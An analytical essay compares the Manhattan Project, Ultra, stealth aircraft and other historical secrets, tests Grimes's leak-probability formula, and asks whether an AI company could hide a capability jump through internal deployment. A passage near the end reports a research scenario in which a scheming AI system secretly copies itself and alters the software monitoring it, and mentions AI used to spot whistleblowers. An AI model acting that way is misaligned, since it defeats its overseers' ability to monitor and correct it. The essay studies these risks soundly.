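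Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, explains why Bush, Conant and Groves all wanted the report published. Bush and Conant thought citizens needed basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves worried that the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the project would want to talk after Hiroshima and, if they did not know what was still secret, might gradually give everything away. He preferred to release some information that workers could discuss and require them to keep everything else secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report* reproduces his foreword, in which he threatens anyone who discloses more with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

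Groves, Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, drew up rules for what the Smyth Report could include. A piece of information had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be harmless, meaning that competent scientists already knew it or could guess it, that it had no real bearing on making bombs, or that a team of 15 in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Tolman checked the final draft against the rules paragraph by paragraph.

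Under the rules, the Smyth Report omitted most of what a bomb builder would need, including the weapon's design work, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of its chemistry, and the nature of the barriers that separated uranium at Oak Ridge. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) describes how Smyth left out numerical constants before anyone asked him to, and then had to delete his comments on the choice of the Los Alamos site. Oppenheimer disliked the chapter on his laboratory.

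The report was therefore mostly about physics, although chemists and engineers had done much of the hardest work. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls it "brilliantly misleading" for this reason. Wellerstein accepts that security pushed the report toward physics but thinks people underestimate the simpler explanation that physicists ran much of the project and saw the bomb as their achievement. He rejects the historian Jimena Canales's theory that officials played down chemistry so that the public would not associate the bomb with poison gas. He found no document to support it, and officials began to worry about that association only after Hiroshima, when the text was already finished.

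Publication was controversial even inside the project. Groves and Conant spent two hours on August 2 assuring Stimson that the report would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. The Quebec Agreement required British consent to release information. James Chadwick, the head of the British scientific team, at first could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish, but he came to agree that a limited official account might protect the essential secrets. Truman made the final decision on August 9, after hearing from Stimson, Groves, Bush and others.

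One deletion went badly wrong. A running reactor produces substances that absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, which physicists call poisoning. The Army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen effect of this kind very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret. Princeton University Press left the sentence out of its edition that September.

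The Soviet translation of the Smyth Report, printed in about 30,000 copies in early 1946, generally followed the Princeton edition but included the sentence that edition had left out. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail and that the information was certainly compromised. A British government edition apparently kept the sentence too, so deleting it protected nothing and showed careful readers that the Americans thought it was important. It is unclear how much the sentence helped Soviet reactor designers. In 1962 Smyth still listed the effect it described among the secrets his report had not disclosed, but the report had withheld only the details, including which substance was responsible.

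Critics thought the Smyth Report as a whole gave away too much. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called it a serious breach of security in 1947. The French nuclear chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt said the information was invaluable to other countries because it showed them which methods could succeed, although he thought publishing it was wise on balance. Smyth argued that Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb was possible. He also said he lost any doubts about publishing when he learned how much the spies had passed on.

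Smyth was probably right that the report gave the leaders of the Soviet program little they did not already have. But any Soviet engineer could read a published book, while the Soviet government had to restrict stolen documents to a few people to protect its spies. Publishing the report therefore did risk spreading the information further, and Groves accepted that risk to keep better control of the remaining secrets.

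### Announcing stealth in stages

Aviation Week reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for research on aircraft that could escape radar, and articles about the Lockheed and Northrop designs followed. On August 22, 1980, about ten weeks before the presidential election, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States was developing stealth technology, which he said "alters the military balance significantly". He did not say that the Air Force had already ordered the F-117.

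Brown's announcement shocked the program's managers. Mahnken writes that it was partly meant to deflect criticism of President Carter, who had cancelled the B-1 bomber. Republicans accused the administration of using a military secret for political gain. The managers also faced the problem that the F-117, about two years from deployment, would soon need more money than the Pentagon could easily hide.

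The Reagan administration kept the F-117 secret for eight years. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it against Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal that it existed. A toy company began selling a model "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that year, though it looked little like the real aircraft. The government was more open about the cost of the B-2 bomber. In June 1986, under pressure from Congress, the Air Force published the total in a fact sheet.

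American officials also spread false information about stealth, if Green and Long's sources are right. In the early 1980s French intelligence obtained internal KGB documents showing which Western technologies the Soviet intelligence service wanted. A chief architect of the CIA's response later claimed that the Pentagon used this knowledge to introduce misleading details about stealth aircraft. Green and Long see such deception as a way to temporarily escape the trade-off they describe, because a government can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works.

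The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on November 10, 1988, two days after the presidential election. According to Mahnken, the Reagan administration had waited because of its earlier accusation against Carter. The Air Force displayed the B-2 on November 22. F-117s first saw combat in December 1989 in Panama, which had no serious air defenses. The public first saw the F-117 up close in April 1990, when the Air Force showed two at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

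### Why officials disclosed and why they chose the date

The table lists the most plausible reasons in each case for why officials disclosed something at all and, separately, why they did so on a particular day.

| Disclosure | Why disclose | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Truman's remark, July 1945 | To avoid angering an ally | The United States was about to use the bomb |
| Smyth Report, August 1945 | To inform citizens and limit leaks | The bombings had revealed the project |
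| Stealth technology, August 1980 | The budget was becoming hard to hide | Criticism over the B-1 during a campaign |
| F-117, November 1988 | Pilots needed to fly and train normally | The election was over |

Of these motives, the 1980 election is the hardest to dismiss. Growing budgets explain why the Pentagon could not keep stealth secret for many more years, and press leaks meant Brown gave away less than his critics suggested. But neither explains why he could not have waited until after the November vote. The 1988 disclosure, by contrast, had a strong operational reason. Two F-117s had crashed during night flights, and after the announcement the unit could also fly by day.

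Deterrence does not appear in the table, although it is the main political benefit in Green and Long's theory. Brown wanted the Soviet Union to take notice, but the evidence about the timing mostly concerns American politics. Stealth fits the theory only partly. The United States had reason to hide it because it had no equivalent replacement, but also reason to reveal it because American intelligence expected a slow Soviet response. Officials did some of each, and the theory does not determine which year they should have chosen.

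Mahnken offers another reason why strategy often doesn't decide when a capability is revealed. The people who buy weapons want to advertise their progress to protect their funding, security officers want to hide everything, and military units need enough openness to train. He thinks only the most senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense, can weigh all these interests. Those officials are also the most exposed to elections and Congress.

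### Whether disclosure made the Soviet Union spend more

A government might also reveal a weapon to make its rival waste money on defenses. Mahnken argues that stealth served this purpose. He reports that after the Air Force deployed the F-117, the Soviet military raised its air defense budget by 8 percent a year to buy new radars, missiles and interceptors.

This is weak evidence that disclosure raised Soviet spending. The figure comes from one page of Westwick's book on stealth, and Soviet military budgets were secret. The dates are a bigger problem, because the Air Force deployed the F-117 five years before admitting it existed. Any increase during those years must have been a response to something other than that admission, such as Brown's announcement, press reports or spies. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes, an American electronics company, had sold the Soviets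 information about the B-2's radar.

The Soviet Union had other reasons to spend more on air defense. The United States was openly building a new version of the B-1, designed to fly under Soviet radar, and the Soviets had spent about 15 percent of their military budget on air defense for decades. While asking Congress for money in 1987, Weinberger said that American bombers had forced the Soviets to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in strategic air defense. He was referring to bombers in general.

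There is better evidence that the Soviets could not counter stealth quickly. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985, gave the CIA a good understanding of Soviet research. In 1985 American intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets had learned enough to anticipate the threat, but it found no evidence that they had a system to defeat it. Brown's partial disclosure therefore seems to have done little military harm to the United States.

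The case of earlier American bombers is more convincing because it involves specific weapons. Mahnken attributes two expensive Soviet programs, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, to American plans for very fast, high-flying aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and its bombers switched to flying at low altitude, so the Soviets had prepared for the wrong threat.

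Mahnken's most elaborate example is a deception aimed at the Soviet Union. In 1983 and 1984 the United States ran four tests of an interceptor meant to destroy a missile warhead by hitting it. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think the test had succeeded, but the first three attempts missed by too much. For the fourth, officials abandoned the explosives, illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and then announced a hit.

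Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his government believed American technology "had scored again". His account shows that Soviet leaders took American missile defense seriously, but it doesn't show that the rigged test changed their spending. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because discovery would have damaged the reputation of American technology. The *New York Times* reported in 1993 that the test had also fooled Congress.

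## How long secrecy held in each case

Officials chose when to announce the atomic bomb and the F-117, so how long each stayed secret partly reflects how long they wanted to hide it. It also depends on who counts as an outsider and how much an outsider had to learn before the secret was out.

### Dating each secret

The table measures each delay from the program's start and from its first working capability. For the Manhattan Project, these dates are August 1942, when the Army took it over, and July 1945, when the Trinity test took place. For Bletchley Park, they are 1939, when its wartime work began, and 1940, when decrypts were first used. For stealth, they are 1974, when DARPA began studying it, and December 1977, when Have Blue first flew. I round the figures to whole years, and a minus sign means the group knew before the capability worked.

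| Program | Outside group | When it knew | Years from start | Years from first working capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Adversaries (Germany and Japan) | August 1945 | 3 | 0 (three weeks) |
| Manhattan Project | Ally (Soviet Union) | 1942 | 0 | −3 |
| Manhattan Project | Legislature, seven members | February to June 1944 | 2 | −1 |
| Manhattan Project | Most of the legislature, and the public | August 1945 | 3 | 0 (three weeks) |
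| Ultra | Adversary (Germany) | 1974 | 35 | 34 |
| Ultra | Ally (United States) | Early 1941 | 2 | 1 |
| Ultra | Ally (Soviet Union, through a spy) | By 1943 | 4 | 3 |
| Ultra | Legislature and public | 1974 | 35 | 34 |
| Stealth | Adversary (Soviet Union) | 1975 | 1 | −2 |
| Stealth | Ally (Britain), about the F-117 | Late 1985 | 11 | 8 |
| Stealth | Legislature, by regular reports | From December 1987 | 13 | 10 |
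| Stealth | Public, about the technology | August 1980 | 6 | 3 |
| Stealth | Public, about the F-117 | November 1988 | 14 | 11 |

The Manhattan Project is the most famous of these secrets, but it hid a working bomb for only three weeks before the bomb was used. For the three years before that, it was hiding an attempt that might have failed. The British were breaking German ciphers every day during the war, and they kept this secret for another 29 years after it ended.

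Other defensible starting points would change these durations. The American government set up its first uranium committee in 1939, and counting from then, the bomb was secret for six years. Polish mathematicians first broke the German army's Enigma in 1932, 42 years before the public learned of it. If stealth became a working capability only when the F-117 entered service in October 1983, the Pentagon hid it from the public for five years rather than 11.

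How long a secret held depends even more on whether "knowing" means knowing the principle, the existence of a program or its technical details. American newspapers discussed the principle of an atomic bomb in 1939, six years before the public learned that one existed. Attentive readers learned from Marshall's published letter in 1945 that the Allies had been reading German codes. The public learned of Ultra in 1974, and the British government released the technical report on the Lorenz cipher only in 2000. A writer can therefore choose a date that makes secrets seem either to last or to leak. For a hidden capability jump, the right date is usually when outsiders learned that the working capability existed, because people who know only the principle cannot tell whether anyone has achieved it.

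### A formula for the chance of exposure

Intuitively, a secret shared by many people cannot last. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) turns this intuition into a formula for testing conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings.

Suppose that N people share a secret, that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently of one another. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then

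L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People | Years | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
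| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, because it is the most favorable to people keeping a secret.

Assuming the Manhattan Project involved 125,000 people for three years, and each person had a 0.999996 chance of not leaking in a given year, the chance that nobody leaked in a year is 0.999996^125,000, or 0.61. The yearly leak rate is therefore 0.39, which adds up to 1.18 over three years. The chance of at least one leak in that time is L = 1 − exp(−1.18) = 0.69.

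Assume that 10,000 people kept the Bletchley Park secret for the 29 years from 1945 to 1974. The yearly rate is only 0.039, but it adds up to 1.14 over the whole period, so L, the probability of a leak, is 0.68. Each of the two secrets therefore had a little less than one chance in three of lasting as long as it did. The chance that both would last is about one in ten, which is low but not low enough to refute the formula.

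Grimes used the yearly probability of a leak as the number of leaks to expect each year. Because a probability can't exceed 1, his formula never gives more than one expected leak a year, however large the group. This is why he found that a conspiracy of 411,000 people would almost certainly fail within 3.7 years and one of 714,000 within 3.2. Multiplying N, p and t directly gives 1.5 expected leaks for the Manhattan Project and raises its chance of exposure from 0.69 to 0.78. The result for Bletchley Park barely changes.

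Grimes also made a mathematical error in modelling a group that shrinks as its members die. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had multiplied the whole period by the leak rate at the end of that period, when the fewest people were left. One of his graphs therefore showed the chance of exposure rising to 38 percent after 29 years and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

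Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the changing rate over the whole period:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

Here N(s) is the number of people still alive after s years. If N is constant, this reduces to the original formula, so the result for the Manhattan Project doesn't change. If Bletchley Park's staff were 25 on average in 1945, about a tenth had died by 1974 by the mortality formula Grimes used, which lowers the chance of exposure only from 0.68 to about two-thirds.

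The value of p is a much bigger problem. Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could draw a general figure from three cases when one case's figure was more than 50 times larger than the others. With the FBI figure, the chance of exposure is 95 percent for the Manhattan Project and almost 100 percent for Bletchley Park.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, by the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), argues for a lower estimate. Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when he thought the study became unethical because penicillin could have cured the men. Hagen replies that officials had deceived the men from the beginning, in 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. That lowers p to about 2.6 in a million, and the two wartime probabilities of exposure to 0.57 and 0.53. Across reasonable choices of p, exposure therefore ranges from slightly more likely than not to almost certain.

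### What the formula leaves out

The Manhattan Project stayed secret even though its security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information and a Cleveland newspaper described Los Alamos. This contradicts Grimes's assumption that one leak ends a secret, and Grimes's own examples also fit the assumption badly. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little changed. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had documents. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout the study, and nothing happened when a group of Black professionals sent an editorial about it to two national newspapers.

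Leaks often failed to expose a secret because people did not believe them, as with the 1967 Polish book on Enigma. A leak has to reach someone who believes it and can persuade others, which usually takes proof. Grimes's formula does not account for this, so it overstates the risk that each person who talks will expose the secret.

He also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. At Los Alamos nearly everybody kept quiet, but Fuchs and Hall sought out someone to tell. Their contacts worked for a single foreign government, which had good reason to protect its sources. The formula treats all outsiders alike, so it cannot describe a secret that the Soviet Union knew and American voters did not.

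Compartmentalization makes N hard to define, because most Manhattan Project workers did not know the secret. If only 1,000 people knew, Grimes's formula puts the chance of exposure over three years at about 1 percent. But that calculation is inconsistent, because Grimes estimated p by counting every NSA employee, including the many who had never heard of PRISM. Counting only those who knew about PRISM would raise p. The smaller N and the higher p cancel out only if the same share of the workforce knew the secret in both organizations, and nobody knows those shares.

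Hagen wants readers to judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Some of his examples, such as supposed confessions to the Kennedy assassination, are much weaker than his objections to the arithmetic. He still accepts that, other things being equal, a large secret is more likely to come out than a small one, which is about as much as the formula can support.

### The secrets that never came out

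Studies of how long secrets last can include only secrets that were exposed. Grimes estimated p from these, so his figure is too high if many others have survived. He acknowledged this possibility but argued that he had more than made up for it by counting far too many people in each case. Neither he nor his critics can settle the point, because nobody can count the secrets that remain hidden.

Writers on AI also chose the three programs in the table because they stayed hidden, so the table leaves out the best-kept and worst-kept secrets.

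The figures also don't measure how long secrecy could have held. The American government ended the Manhattan Project's secrecy by using the bomb, so three years is a minimum. The real limit may not have been much longer, since members of Congress were growing restless and rumors were spreading in Washington. The Pentagon likewise announced the F-117 when it chose to. Of the three, only Ultra's secrecy ended with a former insider's book, 29 years after the war.

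### Three secrets that lasted for decades

**Public-key cryptography.** Traditional ciphers require the sender and recipient to share a secret key beforehand, and distributing keys was a constant problem for armed forces. In the 1960s James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the successor to Britain's wartime codebreaking school, read a 1944 Bell Telephone report about hiding speech on a telephone line. The recipient added noise to the line that an eavesdropper could not subtract but the recipient could. Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that this showed him two people might communicate securely without sharing a key, as long as the recipient took part in the encryption.

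Ellis proved in an internal report of January 1970 that this was possible in principle. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it, and working them out from the product is extremely difficult. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

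The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976 without knowing about the British work. Three researchers at MIT described essentially the same method as Cocks's in April 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its discoveries until December 16, 1997 (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Non-Secret Encryption*), three weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ kept its secret for almost 28 years, but its lead over the public lasted only about six years for the basic idea and three and a half for Cocks's method. Outsiders then found at least one kind of scheme that GCHQ had not thought of, though that scheme proved weak. Ellis explains that agencies normally release such work only when they are sure that further secrecy would bring no benefit. That is a much stricter test than whether the benefits of secrecy still justify it.

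**The CORONA satellites.** President Eisenhower approved CORONA, the first American satellite program to photograph the Soviet Union successfully, in February 1958. Officials disguised it as a scientific program called Discoverer. Internal papers collected in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) show that secrecy began to weaken within months. That June, Richard Bissell, who ran the program for the CIA, asked how much of it an *Aviation Week* article had described. A colleague reassured him that the article combined a few facts with speculation and "obvious deduction".

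CORONA's first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more pictures of the Soviet Union than U-2 spy planes had taken in four years. By April 1962 the CIA was assessing what Soviet officials knew about the satellites from the American press and from watching them pass overhead. Britain was receiving CORONA's pictures by the beginning of 1963.

The American public had to wait much longer for an official admission. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) reports that by 1972 the defense secretary was telling the White House that the satellites were "widely known". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, still refused to acknowledge them. President Carter acknowledged them on October 1, 1978, to convince voters that the United States could catch the Soviet Union cheating on an arms treaty. President Clinton released CORONA's pictures in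 February 1995, 37 years after the program began and almost 23 after its last flight.

**Soviet biological weapons.** The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its program to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that officially made civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the program.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government publicly raised its suspicions the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the team that disproved it. The program continued, and in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described it. President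 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Grimes's formula counts only leaks by people who share the secret, so it does not cover accusations by outsiders.

### What best explains how long a secret lasts

The six cases are too few and differ in too many ways to separate the causes statistically, but they allow some comparisons.

Size explains less than Grimes's formula suggests. The Manhattan Project had the most workers and the shortest secret, but the secret ended because the United States bombed a city, which didn't require any of the 125,000 workers to talk. The Soviet program employed far more people than GCHQ's handful of mathematicians, and its secret still lasted many years. A police state that controlled the press and severely punished disclosure could hide a large workforce more easily than a democracy.

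Programs with a large physical footprint make outsiders ask questions. People noticed the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, the crashes of aircraft from Tonopah, and the deaths in Sverdlovsk well before they learned what was behind them, and officials used the interval to offer cover stories. Bletchley Park and GCHQ produced mostly paper, so outsiders had little to see.

How visibly a technology was used best explains when the public found out about it. An atomic bomb cannot be used secretly, but a decrypted message can if its user takes enough care to provide another explanation for how they got the information. The Air Force could fly the F-117 at night in Nevada for years, but it couldn't use the plane for normal training and combat without people seeing it. Visibility doesn't explain when rivals found out, because the Soviet Union learned of the bomb and of stealth through spies and trade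 magazines before either worked.

A secret discovery stops giving its owner an advantage once others make it independently, even if the owner keeps the secret. GCHQ kept hiding its mathematics for 21 years after Diffie and Hellman published the central idea, when all that remained to hide was who had thought of it first. A secret can therefore be nearly worthless for most of the time it is kept, so its duration is a poor guide to how long its owner was ahead.

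When hostilities ended, officials lost their best reason for secrecy but found others. After 1945 the British still wanted secrecy because some countries were using machines like Enigma. CORONA's cameras had been obsolete for years when the Cold War ended, and reviewers concluded that releasing the pictures posed no threat to national security. *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (Ruffner, 1996), a CIA historian's account, describes how the release nevertheless stalled in 1994. Officials were no longer worried about Moscow, but they feared that releasing the old pictures would lead American citizens to request newer ones under the Freedom of Information Act.

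## What carries over to a hidden jump inside an AI company

Ultra stayed secret for decades because the British could act on a decrypt without showing it to anyone. An AI company can similarly use a new model without showing it to outsiders. *Internal deployment* means using a model inside the company that made it, before or without releasing it to the public. The most valuable internal use may be research on the next model. Outsiders would see the company's products but not the model that helped design them.

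*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, cites a comparison between companies that master such systems early and wartime codebreakers, whose advantage came from a capability that very few people understood. This fits better than the usual comparison with the atomic bomb, which nobody could use in secret. It fails in one respect, because Ultra was a clandestine capability that Germany could have ended by changing its ciphers, while a rival that learns about a company's faster research cannot switch that research off. The company would mainly be hiding from people who might copy the system, steal it or interfere with it.

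### The case for expecting secrecy

The 2025 essay on secret intelligence explosions makes the fullest case that an AI company might hide a capability jump. It predicts that companies will build AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, and argues that such a company would gain more by using its best system than by selling it. The company would also have reasons to hide the system. Rivals who heard about it might spend more to catch up, and a foreign government might try to steal it. The company's own government might take the company over, or shut the work down after a public panic about safety or jobs. A friendly government might want secrecy too, because large military projects are secret by default.

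Stix and colleagues add an economic reason. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers an AI company has, so a system that could replace them would be worth more to the company in internal use than it could earn from subscriptions. They also expect a "winner takes all" market, in which a company has little reason to sell rivals the tools they need to catch up.

They illustrate the possible speed with a rough calculation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. It has been improving about threefold a year, so after t years it has grown by a factor of 3^t. Suppose an AI system raised the yearly improvement to ninefold. The time needed to make one ordinary year's progress would then be the solution of

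9^t = 3

which is half a year. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but because the gains compound, it only doubles the speed. Research that really ran three times as fast would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year and make a year's progress in four months. The ninefold figure is an assumption, and the calculation cannot show whether an AI system could achieve it. But if the gains came from better software, the company would need little new hardware, and outsiders might get no warning.

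The essay's most original argument is that AI workers would keep secrets better than people. It describes an imaginary military project in North Korea whose staff cannot leave, take frequent lie-detector tests and have all their conversations monitored. Such rules make people miserable and slow, but they would be much less of a burden with AI systems, which cannot go home and whose memories the company can erase. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could move the employees they replaced to other teams to avoid a noticeable wave of departures.

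Most of this is a hypothetical account of what a company could do. The strongest evidence is for the delay between a company's first use of a model and the model's release.

### How far internal models run ahead

According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and its Voice Engine speech system for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies use much of this time for safety testing, so a delay alone is not evidence of concealment.

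A constant release delay can hide a growing gap between a company's best work and its public models. A six-month delay leaves public models behind by a factor of about 1.7 if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by a factor of 3 if it improves ninefold. The essay therefore predicts that progress will look gradual inside the companies and sudden outside them.

In October 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual view of the gap when it posted 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took, on average,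 about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

The release resembles Harold Brown's announcement of stealth in 1980, because OpenAI revealed what the model could do but kept the model to itself. Mathematicians could check the proofs but could not test the model on their own problems. The release counts against the prediction that companies will hide their best work, since OpenAI publicized a result it could have kept secret. But the company chose the subject and the date, and outsiders can infer little from success in mathematics about how much a model speeds up AI research.

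Outsiders have better evidence on AI research itself, though mostly about released models. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* cited an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that GPT-5 had about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. An AI research workforce is therefore a much less speculative idea than it was when the essay appeared.

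In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. As in the 1944 briefings, a few outsiders learn what the organization is doing. But METR's staff can examine the work themselves and publish what they find, whereas Rayburn and his colleagues were not experts, had promised to keep quiet and heard only from people who wanted money. Six people can still miss things, and they have access because the company agreed to it.

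### The features compared

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Ultra | Stealth | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 125,000 at the peak | About 10,000 at Bletchley Park | About 2,500 at Tonopah | Thousands of technical staff, perhaps fewer later |
| Physical footprint | Huge plants | Mostly paper | A remote airfield | Data centers |
| Money | Congress, under vague headings | Several ministries, partly disguised | Congress, partly hidden | Investors and customers |
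| Users | The military | Military commands | The Air Force | The public and businesses |
| Main thieves | Soviet spies | A Soviet spy | Soviet spies | Foreign governments and rival companies |
| Final authority | The president | The prime minister | The president and defense secretary | Executives and directors |

### Employees and AI workers

Employees are the most obvious obstacle to secrecy. They change jobs, often to work for a rival, and they talk to friends and reporters. Hundreds of them would probably notice if research suddenly accelerated. On the Manhattan Project, Groves could read his workers' mail and have a suspected spy drafted, and most workers believed that talking would help the enemy. A company in peacetime relies on contracts, lawsuits and the threat of dismissal.

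A company would need to trust far fewer people, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies in the thousands. The essay suggests that AI systems could watch employees' computers and identify likely whistleblowers so that managers could keep them away from sensitive work. AI assistants could also give each employee only the information a task required. This might remove the main drawback of compartmentalization, the delay Szilard complained about, because an assistant with access to two compartments could pass on just the missing piece of an answer.

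A smaller group means fewer possible leakers, but whether anyone believes a leak matters as much. The essay describes a researcher announcing online that the intelligence explosion has begun. Many readers would take it for the usual exaggeration about AI. A Polish book that revealed in 1967 that Enigma had been broken met much the same reaction. One reader of the essay replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the system doing research by itself or a large set of internal papers. This analogy is strong, since documents also made Edward Snowden's claims believable.

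The claim that AI workers keep secrets better assumes that the company controls them, and Stix and colleagues worry that it might not. They call an AI system *scheming* if it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and researchers have already seen clumsy forms of this in experiments. In one of their scenarios, a system doing AI research makes hidden copies of itself and alters the software meant to monitor it. Such a system would keep secrets from the company, and it might also send information or a copy of itself outside. None of the historical programs had workers like this, so history offers little help in judging how well they would keep secrets.

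### Data centers, investors and customers

Critics of the secrecy argument point out that data centers are enormous, use a great deal of electricity, and can be photographed by satellites. The essay argues in reply that companies would build most of them before an intelligence explosion began, and that a data center looks the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running AI researchers. The Manhattan Project supports this reply, because almost none of the people who lived near its plants knew what the plants made.

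A careful outsider might calculate that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using. That would be difficult, because only the company knows how much computing its models need. The company could also serve customers a small model that needs little computing and use the rest of its chips for research.

Smaller experiments would leave even less to see. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight high-end chips' worth of computing. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers still need big experiments to find out which to use. Outsiders can therefore tell from the footprint of AI research which organizations could make a jump, but not whether one of them has.

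Money is a more serious obstacle. The essay estimates that an intelligence explosion could cost from $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the most useful range. Private investors have paid for projects of this size, including the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion). But the tunnel's investors knew what they were buying. Investors in AI companies look at growth in users and revenue, and a company that stopped releasing products would have little to show them.

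A company could get around this by selling older models and spending the revenue on secret research, or by confidentially briefing a few large investors. The first option makes the comparison with 1944 misleading, because Groves came to need more money than he could spend quietly and a profitable company might never do so. It could then keep the secret from everyone who paid for the research.

Selling to customers works against secrecy. A company may need their feedback to train good models, and a successful product helps it recruit. Every product also shows rivals some of what the company can do. None of the three government programs had to sell anything to the public, so their secrecy could be more complete than an ordinary AI company's. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence as an exception. Its stated plan was to sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable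 than people, so it would probably keep all its earlier systems to itself.

### Rivals close behind

A secret jump would give any company only a short lead. GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted only a few years, even without several well-funded competitors working on the same problem. One reader of the essay argued that competition would make a small lead less valuable too, since a cheap, slightly older model can do much of the same work. The reader also doubted that AI would advance in a sudden jump, because more intelligence often brings diminishing returns.

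These are good reasons to doubt that a secret could last years, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could last a few months, which is enough for the argument. If research ran nine times faster, three months of secrecy would allow more than two years of progress at the old speed. Whether research could speed up that much depends on how heavily it relies on large experiments, which researchers disagree about.

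Ord expects secrets to leak even faster from companies than they did from Los Alamos, because Los Alamos was a wartime government project with extreme security. He thinks a belief in open technology could motivate leakers now as communist sympathies did then. This is his reply to the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so well, because Western universities had unusually many communist sympathizers.

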